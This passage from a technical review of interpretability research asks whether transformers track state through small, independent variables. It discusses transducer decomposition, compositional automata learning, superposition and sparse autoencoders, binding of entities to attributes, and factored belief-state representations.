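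The shortcuts also generalised poorly. In the parity task, the network reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s, which an automaton can track with two states. Accuracy fell when the proportion of 1s differed from that in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. A likely explanation is that the networks counted all the 1s and then converted the total to odd or even, which fails for totals that were rare in training. A recurrent network made no errors on these tests. Transformers could also learn the step-by-step solution when they wrote out intermediate states and favoured recent positions.

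The two-state automaton has no variable for the total number of 1s. Someone who searched these networks' activations for the smallest automaton's variables could find a different set of variables, with its own errors. The smallest automaton's variables are therefore only a first guess at what a trained transformer computes.

### Splitting a system by its inputs and outputs

Another approach uses the signals passing between a system's parts. A transducer is a machine that receives an input at each step, emits an output and updates its memory. Connecting two transducers so that the second receives the first one's inputs and outputs makes a larger transducer whose memory is the pair of smaller memories. A cascade is a special case of this construction. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the smaller transducers from the larger one.

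The method begins with a collection of observed processes and memory variables. It looks for the smallest group of outputs that, with some of the memory variables, could form a transducer driven by all the other observed processes. The remaining memory variables must also be enough to generate the remaining processes without this group. If both conditions hold, the group becomes a module, and the search continues with what is left.

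The test for a transducer measures how much knowing the past helps predict a module's future outputs and memory when we already know its current memory and all its inputs from now on. Boyd and colleagues call this quantity "intransducibility" and prove that it is zero exactly when the module is a transducer. This is close to Myhill and Nerode's definition of a state, since the memory has to contain everything about the past that helps predict the module's future.

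If the memory variables are unknown, a second test uses only inputs and outputs. It measures how much past outputs reveal about future inputs beyond what past inputs already reveal:

AC[X ⇒ Y] = Σₜ I(Y before t ; X from t on | X before t)

Here X is the input, Y is the output and I is the conditional mutual information. If this "acausality" is above zero, Y contains advance information about X, so X alone can't be driving Y. If it is zero, some transducer could produce Y from X.

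Boyd and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary Mars rover. The camera images depend on the motor commands through the rover's position, so navigation forms one module. The rover doesn't affect the weather, so the weather forms another. Temperature affects the battery's efficiency and the heater needs battery power, so the method keeps battery and temperature together in one module.

The guarantees hold only if the network of modules has no feedback loops, and if the joint probabilities are known or the data are good enough to estimate the information measures over time. The sums run over infinitely many steps, so a practical calculation also needs a finite horizon or an assumption about how the sums converge. When several smallest groups pass the test, choosing a different one can lead to a different decomposition.

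A language model fits these conditions poorly. The method assigns each observed process to one module, but the model produces a single stream of tokens, which all of its variables may affect. If the model continues its own text, each new token also becomes an input to every variable, which creates a loop that the method excludes. Boyd and colleagues mention a transformer's residual stream as an example of a memory process, but someone would first have to divide that stream into separate variables.

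### Learning the parts of a black box

Automata learning can find a system's components even when only the whole system's behaviour is visible. Algorithms such as L\* have produced models of real implementations of internet protocols, but state explosion limits them when a system has many components. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) presents COALA, an algorithm that learns the components separately without being given the number of components or the actions that belong to each.

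COALA assumes that the system consists of components running in parallel, each with its own alphabet of actions. An action that several components share can happen only when all of them allow it, and a component does not change state during actions outside its alphabet. The algorithm starts by assuming that each action belongs to a separate component. It then runs a version of L\* for each component, combines the resulting models and checks whether the combination matches the whole system.

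Suppose the system allows action a followed by action b, but doesn't allow b at the start. If a and b are in separate alphabets, the model for b leaves out a, so both sequences reduce to a single b. That model must allow b because the sequence "a, b" is possible, so the combined model also allows b at the start. No change to the two small models can fix this, so COALA adds a component whose alphabet contains both a and b. If a mistake doesn't show that more actions must share an alphabet, COALA keeps its current alphabets and corrects the component models.

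When the whole system rejects a sequence, at least one component must have blocked it, but the learner can't tell which one from the rejection alone. COALA therefore allows "unknown" as an answer to a question about a component and can withdraw earlier conclusions. Henry and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes with a correct model if a "teacher" answers questions about the whole system correctly. In the worst case, all actions end up in one alphabet, so the system isn't split at all.

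The tests of COALA covered more than 630 systems from three sets of benchmarks. On most of the systems with parallel components, COALA needed far fewer membership queries (questions about whether a particular sequence is possible) than learning the whole system at once, with reductions of up to five orders of magnitude. The number of equivalence queries (checks of whether a complete model is correct) fell by up to one order of magnitude. These savings come from concurrency, so they are much smaller for a system whose parts constantly interact.

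COALA relies mainly on most components ignoring most actions, which is not the case in a language model. Almost any word can affect the topic, the language and the subject of a sentence at once. If every variable responds to every token, all the variables have the same alphabet and COALA cannot separate them. It would not even split the six-state counter into counters modulo 2 and modulo 3. Suppose we add a bell that can ring only in state 0, so that the count affects which actions are possible. Both smaller counters then need tick and ring in their alphabets, so COALA would learn them as a single machine with six states.

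COALA also learns from sequences that can't happen, but a language model gives nearly every token some probability, so an analyst would have to choose a probability below which a token counts as impossible. Henry and colleagues also note that the best existing learning algorithms struggle beyond a few hundred input and output symbols, and GPT-2 has more than 50,000 tokens. However, COALA has to treat its systems as black boxes, while researchers can search a language model's activations for variables directly.

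## Features as candidate state variables

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares finding the variables in a trained neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program without its source code. The network's weights correspond to the program's binary code, and its activations to the computer's memory. A reader can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, so a reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory form separate variables, and then what each one represents.

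Olah argues that researchers must split activations into pieces they can understand independently, because of the "curse of dimensionality". The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by studying inputs one at a time. Programmers can understand programs with just as many possible inputs because the code is far shorter than a list of inputs and outputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, but a weight only determines how one activation affects another, so we can't interpret it until we can interpret the activations.

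Olah's informal note makes the case for small state variables in different terms. It explains why a decomposition would be useful but doesn't show that a trained network has one. The note assumes for the sake of argument that networks operate on a collection of independent features.

"Feature" is hard to define. If a feature is a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes anything a network represents that people don't understand. If it is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that make up a representation, but this makes the fourth premise of the argument, that the variables are independent enough, true by definition. The third premise uses a broader definition, a property that the model represents, which leaves open whether features are independent.

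### Linear representations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. The activation vector h is then a sum of directions w, each multiplied by the current value x of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

If a text is in French and inside a quotation, for example, the vector contains the "French" direction plus the "quotation" direction. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the vector is a linear function of their values.

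A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks represented more of them, using directions that were not all at right angles.

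A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes an activation vector h and computes

c = ReLU(Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀc = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of the matrix M are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, which together form the dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and the numbers in c give the strength of each latent. The vector ĥ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild h. Training minimises

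‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' strengths, multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes most latents to zero. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each latent responds to and whether it matches a feature that the model uses.

### Counting the patterns of active latents

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, exactly 50 of which are active at a time. There are about 10^146 possible on/off patterns, far more than the 10^90 states of a system with 300 yes/no facts, and a list of 16,384 latents is enough to describe them all. However, the number of patterns is a property of the dictionary and is only weak evidence of how many states the model has, so it doesn't establish the compact description of the model's state that the argument for small variables needs.

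The number of possible patterns depends on the size of the dictionary, which the analyst chooses. Training a dictionary of 65,536 latents on the same model, again with 50 active, raises this number to about 10^176. Most of these patterns never occur. GPT-3's 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text can produce at most 5 × 10^11 patterns at any one layer, one per token. Some patterns are impossible because latents exclude one another. For example, five latents for five languages have 32 on/off patterns, but only five occur if exactly one latent is active at a time.

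Even patterns that do occur may not correspond to different states, because the differences between them may not affect any continuation. The count can also miss distinctions between states, because it ignores how strongly each latent is active and covers only one layer at one position. Attention also draws on earlier positions, so two texts can have the same active latents at their last token and still lead to different continuations. The figure of 10^146 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of states.

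Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that only one dictionary is correct under certain conditions, which would make the choice of dictionary less arbitrary. If every vector is a sum of at most K features from a well-behaved dictionary, any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must use at least 2K entries for some vectors. In tests on two models that turn whole texts into single vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. But the theorem assumes that the inputs are varied enough to activate every combination of K features, which is false if any two features exclude each other, as languages or topics often do.

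### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two ways of spreading information over many neurons, using example codes for coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes give 16 coloured shapes, which on/off neurons can represent in several ways.

| Code | Neurons needed | What one neuron stands for |
|---|---|---|
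| Local | 16 | One coloured shape, such as a green square |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing by itself, since each coloured shape has its own pattern over all four |

The local code resembles a single automaton with a separate state for every combination, and the compositional code resembles a set of small variables. The dense code amounts to numbering the combinations in an arbitrary order and writing each number in binary. The text tracker's 4,000 joint states would fit into 12 binary digits this way, but none of the digits would mean anything or have a simple update rule. A network can therefore store its state compactly without variables that a person could interpret.

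A probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) can succeed whether or not the code has a separate feature for that property. The local code has no separate feature for red, but a probe for "red" still works perfectly on it because the probe can add up the neurons for all the red shapes.

Olah calls the eight-neuron code's strategy "composition", because its features combine freely, and the four-neuron code's strategy "superposition". The two strategies compete for the same capacity. A set of m on/off neurons has 2^m patterns. Representing every combination of n features takes 2^n patterns, so n can be at most m. If only one item is ever present at a time, the same neurons can represent 2^m different items.

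Sparse features fall between the states of a single automaton, which occur one at a time, and variables that combine freely, because only a few features are active at once. If 50 of 16,384 features are active, 486 binary digits are enough to give each of the 10^146 possible patterns a different label, while features that combine freely would need 16,384 digits. Reading the features back takes more room than labelling the patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that for a single linear map to recover every sparse combination, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of the number of active features. With more elaborate decoding, it must grow only roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

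Superposition works well for a variable with many values. The tracker's topic variable, for example, could become 50 features, only one of which is active at a time. Superposition works badly for yes/no facts that are each true about half the time, because many of them would be active at once and would interfere with each other if they shared dimensions. A residual stream with 1,024 dimensions, the width of one of the small models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, has room for 300 such facts without overlap, but not for 10,000.

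### Interference as unwanted coupling

Overlapping directions make it harder to read one feature without picking up others. Reading feature i along a direction v gives

v · h = (v · wᵢ)xᵢ + the sum of (v · wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j

The first part is the signal, and the sum is interference. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two yes/no features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both are on, in which case h is zero and both seem to be off. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, this happens once in 10,000 cases on average.

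Two features can be coupled as state variables even if the properties they represent are unrelated in the text. Turning one on can erase the other in the network, so an exact update rule for either has to include both. Three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane have a similar problem. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, which is also the vector when all three are off. No computation that uses only this vector can distinguish the two cases, although a list of features would count them as different joint states.

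In a larger space, each overlap is smaller, but there are more overlaps. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap. For 16,384 directions of equal length in 1,024 dimensions, it implies that the cosine between two directions is typically at least 0.03. If 50 features are active at equal strength and the interference has random signs, the interference with one feature from the other 49 would typically be about a fifth of the signal. A ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove most, but not all, interference of that size.

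Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much SAE latents interact in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one position, removed random subsets of them and recorded the effect on the output. If the latents act separately, the effect of removing several should be the sum of the individual effects. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, this sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained on a typical prompt. When Ma and colleagues replaced the latents with random directions spanning the same space, the unexplained share was about 12%.

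Latents therefore come much closer to acting separately than arbitrary directions do, but they still interact. Accounting for pairwise interactions improved predictions of which subsets of latents would have the largest effects across all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Interactions mattered more when the researchers used combinations of latents to steer a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779. Some of these interactions may be interference and others useful computation, but the experiment doesn't show which are which. It also measures how latents jointly affect one output, whereas an update rule has to give the latents' values after the next token.

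### Computing with features in superposition

Update rules require computation as well as storage. In the coupled text tracker, for example, bracket depth rises only if the token is an opening bracket and no quotation is open. When features share dimensions, a network needs some way to compute such combinations of conditions.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied how to compute "A and B" for every pair of yes/no features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m features, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Their construction instead gives each neuron a random subset of the features and makes it fire if at least two of them are on. A later layer checks whether a particular pair is on by averaging all the neurons that receive both features. Other active features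 also activate some of these neurons, but this is rare when few features are active, so the average stays close to the right answer.

For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of m, even if the input features are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also sketch how error-correcting layers could let a network of width d imitate logical circuits of width about d^1.5 over many steps. These growth rates leave out logarithmic factors that can be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that one such factor is about 25 billion for a million features in the simpler version, where each input feature has its own neuron.

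Hänni and colleagues also show that reading a feature is easier than computing with it. One flat boundary may separate activations with feature A from those without it, and another may do the same for feature B, even when no single feed-forward layer can make "A and B" separable this way. So even if a probe can read a variable, the next layer may not be able to use it in an update rule.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit later found a limit on such computation, in work that Shi and colleagues review. A layer of width m can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with m. But a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can handle at most about m²/log m outputs if it must be able to compute any task from a certain family of pairwise "and" tasks. A particular task may need a much smaller network. So a model may be able to represent far more variables than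 it could update by arbitrary rules.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. In 2025 a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate functions, but other researchers traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a version of the task without the mixing. When training minimised the squared error, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the others. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues also report that each feature used five to seven neurons, and that moving one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons changed the output accordingly.

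This is good evidence about one small network. For larger models, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer with far fewer dimensions than features is consistent with several mechanisms, so counting dimensions can't establish that the layer computes in superposition.

### From a feature to a state variable

To serve as a state variable, a feature needs a set of values, an update rule and an effect on later behaviour. SAE latents have continuous strengths, so the analyst has to choose which strengths count as the same value. As with next-token probabilities, a cutoff is useful only if the model behaves similarly across the strengths it groups together. A variable with several values, such as the language of a text, may correspond to a group of latents.

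An update rule would distinguish between two latents that Cunningham and colleagues found. One is active on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the probability that the next token is "s". It is formally part of the state because it affects the next prediction, but its value depends mostly on the token just read and need not persist after that prediction. The other is active on tokens inside parentheses and helps predict the closing parenthesis. It resembles the tracker's bracket variable because its value has to persist across many tokens.

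Cunningham and colleagues traced the parentheses latent to latents in earlier layers that cause it to activate. This explains how the model computes the latent's value at one position, whereas an update rule has to predict its value at the next position. Such a rule can hold even if the model doesn't store the old value, because the model can recompute the new one from the earlier text.

Many latents depend on context in ways that would complicate these rules. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In the middle layers of the main model tested, around 60% of these lost latents had been active in earlier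 layers, so the model may have used some of the information before it disappeared from the SAE's description. Whether the losses reflect the model or the SAE, a rule for the "shovel" latents would have to take the preceding adjectives into account.

Researchers test whether a feature affects later behaviour by changing it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Shi and colleagues place this intervention test fifth on a scale of six claims about a feature. The first is that some decoder can extract information about the feature, and the last is that an explanation correctly predicts new interventions. A feature can pass the intervention test even if nobody knows how its value changes from one token to the next.

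### Which property belongs to which object

Even a perfect list of active features can leave out which features belong together. "A green square and a blue circle" contains the same colours and shapes as "a blue square and a green circle", so a code with one feature per colour and one per shape has the same four features active for both. The question "What colour is the square?" has a different answer for each text, so the two texts belong to different states. The list of active features is therefore not a state in Myhill and Nerode's sense. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the task of keeping track of such associations the binding problem.

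In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. If the representation of each scene is just the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector, both scenes have the same representation.

The objection also follows from the additivity that makes features attractive. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found that an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for the elephant and for the pink ball, and that "pink" behaves like a direction that can be added to "elephant" or "ball". If both relations held exactly, "an elephant and a pink ball" would have the same vector as "a pink elephant and a ball", since each would be the sum of elephant, pink and ball. The relations hold only approximately,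 so the difference could lie in the part of the vector that the sum leaves out.

One solution is to give each combination its own feature. *PolySAE* (2026) uses the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can have a latent for the company, or it can use separate latents for "star" and "coffee", which don't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. But if every combination has its own latent, the number of latents grows multiplicatively, which small variables were supposed to prevent. A thousand people and 200 countries would need 200,000 latents for the single relation "lives in".

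Another solution is to store objects in separate slots. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme in which the ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By, where A and B are two fixed matrices. Swapping x and y changes the result, and if the matrices are suitably different, a later layer can read each slot separately. (Tensor product representations are an older scheme that binds objects to slots by multiplication.) An SAE trained on these vectors would probably find two latents for each property, one per slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo features". A researcher who didn't know about the slots would take the two latents for unrelated variables.

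### Binding vectors

Transformers can also use their separate residual stream at each token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tested how they do this, using short texts such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They hypothesized that the model attaches a label to each name and the same label to the matching country, and that when asked where Bob lives, it retrieves the country with Bob's label.

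If this is right, the activations at each name and country should be replaceable one at a time, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. They ran LLaMA-30B on a second text with different names and countries, then copied the activations at one country's token into the run on the first text. The model then answered as if Alice lived in the capital of the new country, while its answers about Bob stayed the same. Replacing a name worked similarly. When they swapped the position information of the two names or the two countries, the answers hardly changed, so the labels are not simply positions in the text.

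The labels turned out to be vectors that the model adds to the names and countries:

activation at a name = vector for the name + label vector for names

activation at a country = vector for the country + label vector for countries

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels and used it to swap the labels of the two countries. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, which means the model almost always exchanged the countries. Swapping the labels of both names and countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Labels also transferred between tasks. With three pairs, accuracy was 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, 88% with labels from the original task, and about 30%, close to chance, without labels.

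These results answer the binding objection for simple texts. Ten people who may each live in any of 200 countries have about 10^23 joint states, but the model can represent any of these states with one vector per country and ten labels. The replacements also affect one person's country at a time, as they should if the countries are separate variables. However, Feng and Steinhardt kept the activations at all other tokens in the text fixed during each replacement, so the experiments show how the model uses stored associations but not how it would update them if Alice later moved to Spain. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

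Labels become less reliable as the number of objects grows. Feng and Steinhardt had noticed that the model confused labels whose vectors were close together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 pairs, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". A model asked "Who loves pie?" could find the answer by the position of the pair in the list, by the word "pie", or by a direct pointer to "Ann". The researchers built pairs of texts and copied the activations at the last token from one text to the other. They chose the texts so that each of these three mechanisms would then give a different answer.

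Position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby positions, so neighbouring variables interfered with one another. A description that combined all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities. To describe "what Ann loves" accurately as a state variable, we therefore need several ways of reading it, and their importance depends on where Ann appears in the list.

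More recent work has found structure within the labels. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that state several facts about each person, such as where Sean was born and where he lives now. In two models with 8 billion parameters, they needed only two to five dimensions of the activations at each fact to read one number for the person and another for the relation. Changing either number shifted the model's answer the predicted way, while disturbing the activations along random directions had little or no effect. Because the two numbers vary separately, a model can use one set of labels for people and another for relations instead of a label for every combination.

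*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies another possible part of the label, the context in which a statement holds, since something can be true in a story and false outside it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether labels are independent of the things they label. The test estimates the label vectors from half of the names and applies them to the other half, so a label that worked only for particular names would fail. Binding is also a problem for image models. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often assign properties to the wrong objects, especially when objects share properties, and proposes a way to measure how much information a model's activations contain about the correct pairings.

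## What it means for state variables to be independent

The fourth premise of the argument for small variables is that they are independent enough to keep the description short. But "independent" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### Four meanings of independence

| Property | What it requires of two variables | What it describes |
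|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | Across the data, the value of one gives no information about the value of the other | The text |
| Conditionally independent | Once the next token is known, each has an update that ignores the other | The update rules |
| Separately changeable | An intervention can change one and its effects on the output without affecting the other | The model's behaviour |
| Orthogonal | The model stores them in directions or subspaces at right angles | The activations |

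The argument depends mainly on conditional independence, because it keeps the update tables small. None of the four properties guarantees any of the others.

Suppose language and topic have separate update rules in the text tracker, but most of the French texts in the data are about cooking. The two variables are then conditionally independent but correlated. In the coupled tracker, a network could store quotation and bracket depth in orthogonal directions, and an experimenter could change either one at a given token, but the next depth would still depend on whether a quotation is open. Two uncorrelated features stored in opposite directions along one dimension are not orthogonal, and an experimenter cannot change one without changing the other.

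An experimenter can change two variables separately even if the model reads them along directions that aren't orthogonal. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, for example, moving the activation at right angles to the second direction changes the first reading and leaves the second the same. Orthogonal variables can still interact, because a later layer can combine them so that the effect of one depends on the other.

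Whether two directions are orthogonal also depends on how we measure angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. Such concepts correspond to roughly orthogonal directions only under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. In a transformer's final step, for example, we could stretch the vectors along one direction and shrink the output weights to compensate, which would change the angles without changing any prediction.

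Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that these properties do not always occur together in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They labelled sentences by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found the SAE latent that correlated best with each value, such as past tense. Most latents carried information about only one of the four concepts, but increasing a latent's strength often changed other concepts too. For a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the intended effect was on average about a quarter of the size of all the side effects combined. For the best combination of model and SAE, it was 0.84 times their size. These interventions set each latent to five times its highest normal strength, so smaller changes might have been more selective.

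Ma and colleagues found that changing two SAE latents together had an effect almost exactly equal to the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't establish that each latent controls a separate property, because effects can add up even when latents have large side effects. If one latent raises both positive sentiment and past tense, and another raises only past tense, their effects on past tense can add up perfectly even though the first latent can't change sentiment alone.

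Making features more orthogonal can still help. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study a simplified model in which changing feature j by an amount δ causes an unwanted effect on the output. On average over the features, they bound this effect by a quantity proportional to

δ² × the sum of (fⱼ · fₖ)² over all other features k

where the f's are the features' directions, each of length 1. They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a penalty for overlapping directions and fine-tuned the language model around them. In one maths problem about letters written by Mike, they replaced the "Mike" latent with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624. Stronger penalties made such interventions more isolated without reducing accuracy on maths problems. But the directions overlapped most when there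 was no penalty, so this experiment is evidence that training can make features nearly orthogonal, not that they are so in ordinary models.

### Belief states

In the text tracker, the tokens determine the value of every variable. In a hidden Markov model they usually don't, so the best possible predictor has to work with probabilities. Its belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. When a new token x arrives, the belief state η becomes

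η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities, and **1** is a column of ones. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two histories with the same belief state give every continuation the same probability, so they share a state in Myhill and Nerode's sense. Even a process with three hidden states can have infinitely many belief states, since the probabilities of the hidden states can take infinitely many values. Researchers therefore measure the size of a representation in dimensions instead of counting states. Three probabilities that add up to 1 vary in two dimensions, because any two determine the third.

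There is good evidence that language models can represent belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models long sequences of letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 HMMs. Most of these HMMs were new designs, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the belief state from the residual stream, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

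The researchers also overwrote the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when they wrote in the correct belief state, but became much worse when they wrote in an unrelated one, so the models seem to use this information. However, each test covered the belief about only one small process, so the tests don't show how a model represents beliefs about many variables at once.

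### Two bits that agree

Suppose a process has two hidden bits, A and B, which are fair, independent and never change. The first token reveals only whether they are equal. Before that token, all four combinations have probability 1/4. If the token is "agree", the belief state over the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 becomes

(1/2, 0, 0, 1/2)

Each bit on its own still has an even chance of being 0 or 1. If we store only these separate beliefs and multiply them to reconstruct the joint belief, we get (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), as if the token had never arrived. The amount of information lost is the total correlation, which for two variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Here that is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

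Keeping only separate beliefs about A and B loses information that affects predictions as soon as another token reveals A. The joint belief then determines B, while the separate beliefs still treat both values of B as equally likely. The token "disagree" would have produced the same separate beliefs as "agree", so a description that keeps only those beliefs merges two states that lead to different predictions.

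The same effect makes two speakers' voices dependent once a microphone has recorded their combined sound. It is also common in ordinary text. A story might say that twins either both passed an exam or both failed it, or that exactly one of two suspects is lying. Such a sentence can make two facts strongly dependent without changing the probability of either.

We can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing different variables. If we describe the process by A and by whether the bits agree, the token "agree" reveals the second variable without changing our belief about the first, so no information is lost. But a token that reveals only B would now correlate the two variables. We can divide the four joint states in half in three ways: by A, by B, or by whether they agree. Any two of these can be our variables, but a token that reveals only the third will then correlate them. If all three kinds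 of token can occur, no choice of two bits keeps the beliefs independent after every possible text.

### When separate beliefs are enough

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give an exact condition under which separate updates lose nothing. For every token x, the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ must be a tensor product with one smaller matrix for each factor:

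T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾

The entries of a tensor product are all the products that use one entry from each smaller matrix. If the beliefs about the factors start out uncorrelated, each factor n then has its own update, which uses only its own belief state and its own matrix:

ηₙ′ = ηₙTₙ⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηₙTₙ⁽ˣ⁾**1**ₙ)

The token "agree" fails this condition. Its matrix has 1, 0, 0, 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If it were a tensor product of two matrices with diagonals (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁), we would need a₀b₀ = 1 and a₁b₁ = 1, so none of the four numbers could be zero. But we would also need a₀b₁ = 0, which is impossible.

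For a deterministic automaton, the matrices contain only zeros and ones, and the condition amounts to the strict test for factored transitions from merge-and-shrink. For a random process, the condition also requires each token's probability, given the hidden variables, to be a product of one number per factor. Ghahramani and Jordan's hidden variables change independently but usually don't meet this requirement, because each output depends on all of them. Adding up the variables' scores for each token nearly meets it, but converting the scores into probabilities requires dividing by a total that generally depends on all the variables together.

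If factor n has dₙ hidden states, the joint and separate beliefs vary in the following numbers of dimensions:

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

A joint belief about two bits takes 3 numbers to specify, while separate beliefs about each bit take 2. For thirty bits, the counts are about a billion and 30. When the bits are independent, the separate beliefs determine the joint one, so the smaller representation predicts just as well.

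Factors can meet the condition and still be correlated. Shai and colleagues give the example of a chain in which the first factor's output determines which probability table the second factor uses. The two factors' hidden states can become correlated over time. But the observed token reveals the first factor's output, so a predictor knows which table to use for the second factor without knowing the first factor's hidden state. This resembles a cascade, except that later machines receive the outputs of earlier machines instead of their states.

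### The five-factor experiment

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next token learn separate beliefs. They combined five hidden processes. Three were copies of Mess3, an HMM with three hidden states and three possible outputs. The other two were "Bloch walks" with four possible outputs each. No HMM with finitely many hidden states can generate a Bloch walk, but a slightly more general model can. For both Mess3 and the Bloch walk, the information needed to predict the process varies in two dimensions.

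At each step, each of the five processes produced a sub-token, and each combination of sub-tokens corresponded to one token. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a marker for the start of the sequence. The network received only an arbitrary number for each of the 433 tokens, so nothing in its input showed that tokens 16 and 17, for example, shared four sub-tokens. A joint representation of the beliefs would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one would vary in 5 × 2 = 10.

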